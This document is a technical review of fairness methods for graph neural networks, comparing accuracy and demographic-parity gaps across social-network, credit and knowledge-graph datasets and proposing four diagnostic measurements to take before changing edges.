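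The last two datasets, Sport and Occupation, come from Twitter. Their edges represent who follows whom, and their features come from the text of users' tweets. Sport has 3,508 basketball and baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute and the sport as the label. Occupation has 6,951 users in computer science or psychology, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

On all seven graphs, the GCN was more accurate than the MLP and had a larger ΔSP. Qian and colleagues then tested two fairness methods, FairGNN and NIFTY. FairGNN, which trains against an adversary, cut ΔSP on Syn-1 from 11.0 to 1.8 points, while accuracy fell from 87.0% to 85.1%. On the edited Bail graph, it cut ΔSP only from 10.0 to 9.3 points. NIFTY increased ΔSP on both synthetic graphs. These results provide little evidence about changing edges, since FairGNN doesn't change them and NIFTY dropped only 0.1% of them.

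### Knowledge graphs: higher accuracy, wider gaps

In Sasaki's three knowledge graphs, edges represent relationships such as parent-child or sibling. The sensitive attribute is nationality (Western or not) in YAGO and DBpedia and gender in Wikidata.

Across these three graphs and six common ones, methods designed for fairness often made predictions less fair, as measured by ΔSP. With a GCN as the underlying network, NIFTY was more accurate than the plain GCN on seven of the nine graphs and had a larger ΔSP on eight. FairSIN was more accurate on six and had a larger ΔSP on six. Many of these differences are small, but on DBpedia and Wikidata they are not. The second column below shows how much the groups' true rates of positive labels differ, calculated from the published label counts.

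| Graph | True difference between groups | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, NIFTY | Accuracy, FairSIN | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, NIFTY | ΔSP, FairSIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 2.1 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 24.4 | 23.1 | 22.1 |
| DBpedia | 12.5 | 54.9 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 14.7 | 18.0 |
| Wikidata | 55.7 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 21.1 |

The result on Wikidata looks the worst but is the easiest to explain. The plain GCN's scores imply that it labelled almost everyone a politician, which would make its ΔSP small. In this dataset 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians, so any network that learns to recognise politicians will have a large ΔSP. FairSIN's ΔSP of 21 points is still far below the true difference of 56 points. On DBpedia, all three networks are less accurate than labelling everyone positive would be (61%), so comparing them means little.

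YAGO is the dataset with a real fairness problem. Its two groups have nearly the same rate of positive labels, yet the GCN gave positive predictions to one group 24 percentage points more often. NIFTY and FairSIN reduced that gap by only one or two points.

Sasaki also correlated accuracy with ΔSP over all combinations of method, network and stopping rule. The correlation was 0.88 on YAGO, 0.84 on DBpedia and 0.67 on Wikidata, compared with −0.33 to 0.38 on the other six graphs. He interprets this as a sharper trade-off in knowledge graphs. Part of the correlation probably comes from networks that give nearly everyone the same label, which have low accuracy and a ΔSP near zero.

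These graphs are also very sparse. If edges are counted as in the benchmark's other graphs, people have on average about 1.7 neighbours in YAGO, 1.8 in DBpedia and 3.4 in Wikidata. At δ = 0.25, FairDrop would leave a typical person in YAGO with well under one neighbour in each epoch. Its smaller gap there may therefore come from training the network with very few edges, which would also fit its eight-point loss of accuracy.

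### The same dataset name for different data

These conditions are hard to compare across papers because datasets with the same name can have different edges or labels. Credit has 137,377 edges in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* and 2,873,716 elsewhere. Part of the difference arises because some researchers count each edge once, while others count it in both directions and add a self-edge for each of the 30,000 users. The second method turns 137,377 into 304,754, which is Sasaki's figure, and turns the 1,421,858 edges of Qian and colleagues into 2,873,716.

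The remaining tenfold difference is real, because two versions of Credit are in use, with about 9 and 95 neighbours per user. A stricter similarity threshold could produce the sparser one. The versions also differ in homophily. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues, who probably used the sparse version, report a sensitive homophily of 89% and a label homophily of 67%, compared with 96% and 74% in the dense version. Random linking would give a label homophily of 66%, so the sparse version's edges carry almost no label information.

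Pokec-n has a similar problem. A plain GCN reached 84.9% accuracy in the experiments of Lu and colleagues but 69.7% in those of Ye and colleagues, most likely because they predicted different labels. Sasaki's GCN reached 89.1% on a version with 266 features, in which only 6,299 of the 66,569 users have both a group and a label, and 28% of those labels are positive. The version that Qian and colleagues used has 69 features, and in the data of Ye and colleagues slightly more than half of the labels are positive. Predicting the more common label for every user would be 72% accurate on Sasaki's data but only slightly more than 50% accurate on Ye's. Lu and colleagues' accuracy suggests that their data resembled Sasaki's.

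Even among papers that report a GCN accuracy of about 70% or slightly below on Pokec-n, the GCN's ΔSP varies widely. It is 1.7 points in Ye and colleagues, 2.8 in *Grad2Fair*, 7.8 in Qian and colleagues, and 8.4 in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*. A method that reduces ΔSP by five points in either of the last two papers could not do so in the first two, where it is already below five.

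Data splits, network depth and the rule for choosing the final model probably account for much of this spread. Qian and colleagues propose a common rule that keeps the epochs whose validation accuracy, AUC and F1 are all at least 95% of the best values, and picks the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. It then repeats this with lower thresholds, down to 90%. As printed, the procedure never stops early, so the 90% threshold alone decides the outcome. The rule still prevents some bad choices. When Qian and colleagues instead picked the epoch with the highest AUC for FairGNN on NBA, the network labelled every player negative, with 47.9% accuracy and a perfect ΔSP of zero.

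### When group membership is partly or wholly unknown

An edge rule depends on identifying which edges cross groups, and fairly accurate guesses of people's groups are not enough for that. Suppose the guesses for Pokec-n are right for 95% of users and the errors fall at random. An edge is mislabeled when the guess is wrong for exactly one of its two users, which happens 9.5% of the time. Cross-group edges make up 5% of all edges, so about 4.5% of all edges are correctly marked as cross-group, while another 9% are within-group edges wrongly marked as cross-group. Two thirds of the edges marked as cross-group, which FairDrop is designed to protect, would then be within-group edges, which it is designed to remove.

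The two methods that deal most directly with missing groups leave the edges unchanged. FairGLite, which *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* introduces, works in three steps:

1. It trains a GNN on the people whose group is known and uses it to predict the group of everyone else.
2. It learns a mask for each node's vector that makes the two groups' distributions of vectors as similar as possible, while keeping enough information to predict the labels and reconstruct the edges.
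3. It gives people whose predicted group is uncertain less weight in the fairness terms.

The experiments hid group membership for 40% of the training and validation nodes. On Pokec-n, FairGLite cut ΔSP from 8.4 to 2.3 points while matching the GCN's accuracy of 68.9%. On Pokec-z, it cut ΔSP from 7.5 to 3.1 points but lost 2.8 points of accuracy. Several competing methods differed from FairGLite by no more than the variation between runs. The test is easier than the situation that motivates it, in which fewer than 30% of users disclose their group. The experiments also hid groups at random, whereas Lina and Silva point out that real gaps in such data are rarely random.

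*Grad2Fair* uses no group labels and does not try to guess them. It relies instead on the gradients of the loss, which often differ between groups among the training nodes that a network misclassifies. The method first trains a network on only the nodes it is most confident about, which exaggerates any shortcuts the network has learned. It then measures how strongly the loss responds to each misclassified node's features, and gives nodes with a strong response up to 1 + λ times the normal weight when training the final network.

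With a GCN on Credit, this cut ΔSP from 11.9 to 4.7 points and raised accuracy from 73.8% to 75.0%. The accuracy and F1 imply that the false positive rate rose from about 38% to 60%, so part of the gain comes from labelling more people positive. On Pokec-n, ΔSP fell from 2.8 to 0.9 points and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Both results come from runs without the first training stage, which did more harm than good on these graphs. *Grad2Fair* attributes its weakness on Bail and Credit to their artificial edges, but Pokec-n has real edges.

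Without group labels, a developer also cannot see how large the gap is. *Grad2Fair* uses the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of gradients as a substitute measure. On three families of synthetic graphs, this distance correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with the amount of bias built in. On Pokec-z, however, the two groups' gradients overlapped completely, so the measure could miss a gap in a real graph.

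### Four measurements to take first

Four measurements cover most of these conditions, and none requires building a fairness method:

1. Sensitive homophily, next to the level that random linking would give. If the two are close, the edges carry little group information and changing them is unlikely to help.
2. Cross-group neighbours per node, separately for each group, and the share of nodes that have none. If most nodes have none, deletion cannot balance their neighbourhoods, and only new edges or added cross-group information can.
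3. The accuracy and gap of an edge-free network and of a GNN, with the same features, splits and stopping rule, over several runs. If the edge-free network is as accurate and has a smaller gap, it is the simpler solution. If both have the same gap, the features are the main source. The false positive rate shows whether either network is labelling nearly everyone the same.
4. Label homophily for within-group and cross-group edges separately, next to chance. If cross-group edges match labels much less often, shifting weight towards them will lower accuracy.

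The table applies these to three of the graphs from Qian and colleagues, using their published edge counts. Random linking would give a sensitive homophily of about 50% in all three.

| Measurement | Syn-1 | Occupation | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive homophily | 68% | 62% | 83% |
| Cross-group neighbours per node, out of all neighbours | 4.4 of 13.7 | 4.9 of 12.7 | 13.2 of 77.8 |
| Accuracy, MLP and GCN | 78.8 and 87.0 | 78.6 and 81.7 | 66.9 and 95.2 |
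| ΔSP, MLP and GCN | 1.8 and 11.0 | 21.4 and 25.2 | 30.4 and 81.1 |
| Label homophily, within-group edges | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Label homophily, cross-group edges | 58% | 94% | 78% |

Syn-1 is the best candidate for changing edges because nearly all of its gap appears only when the network uses them. However, shifting weight to cross-group edges would lose label information, and FairGNN closed most of the gap without changing the edges. In Occupation, cross-group edges are almost as informative as within-group ones, so rebalancing would lose little accuracy. But an MLP, which doesn't use edges, already has a 21-point gap, compared with 25 points for the GCN.

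It also helps to check the true labels. In the Sport dataset, 92% of one racial group and 7% of the other have the positive label, so a GCN's ΔSP of 81 is close to the 85-point gap already in the labels. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, a classifier with a ΔSP of zero could be at most 57% accurate on Sport, whatever the edges.

The fourth measurement is the hardest in practice because it needs edges with known labels at both ends. With 500 labelled users in Pokec-z, as in Dai and Wang's experiments, only about 34 of the 617,958 edges would qualify, and perhaps two would connect users from different groups.
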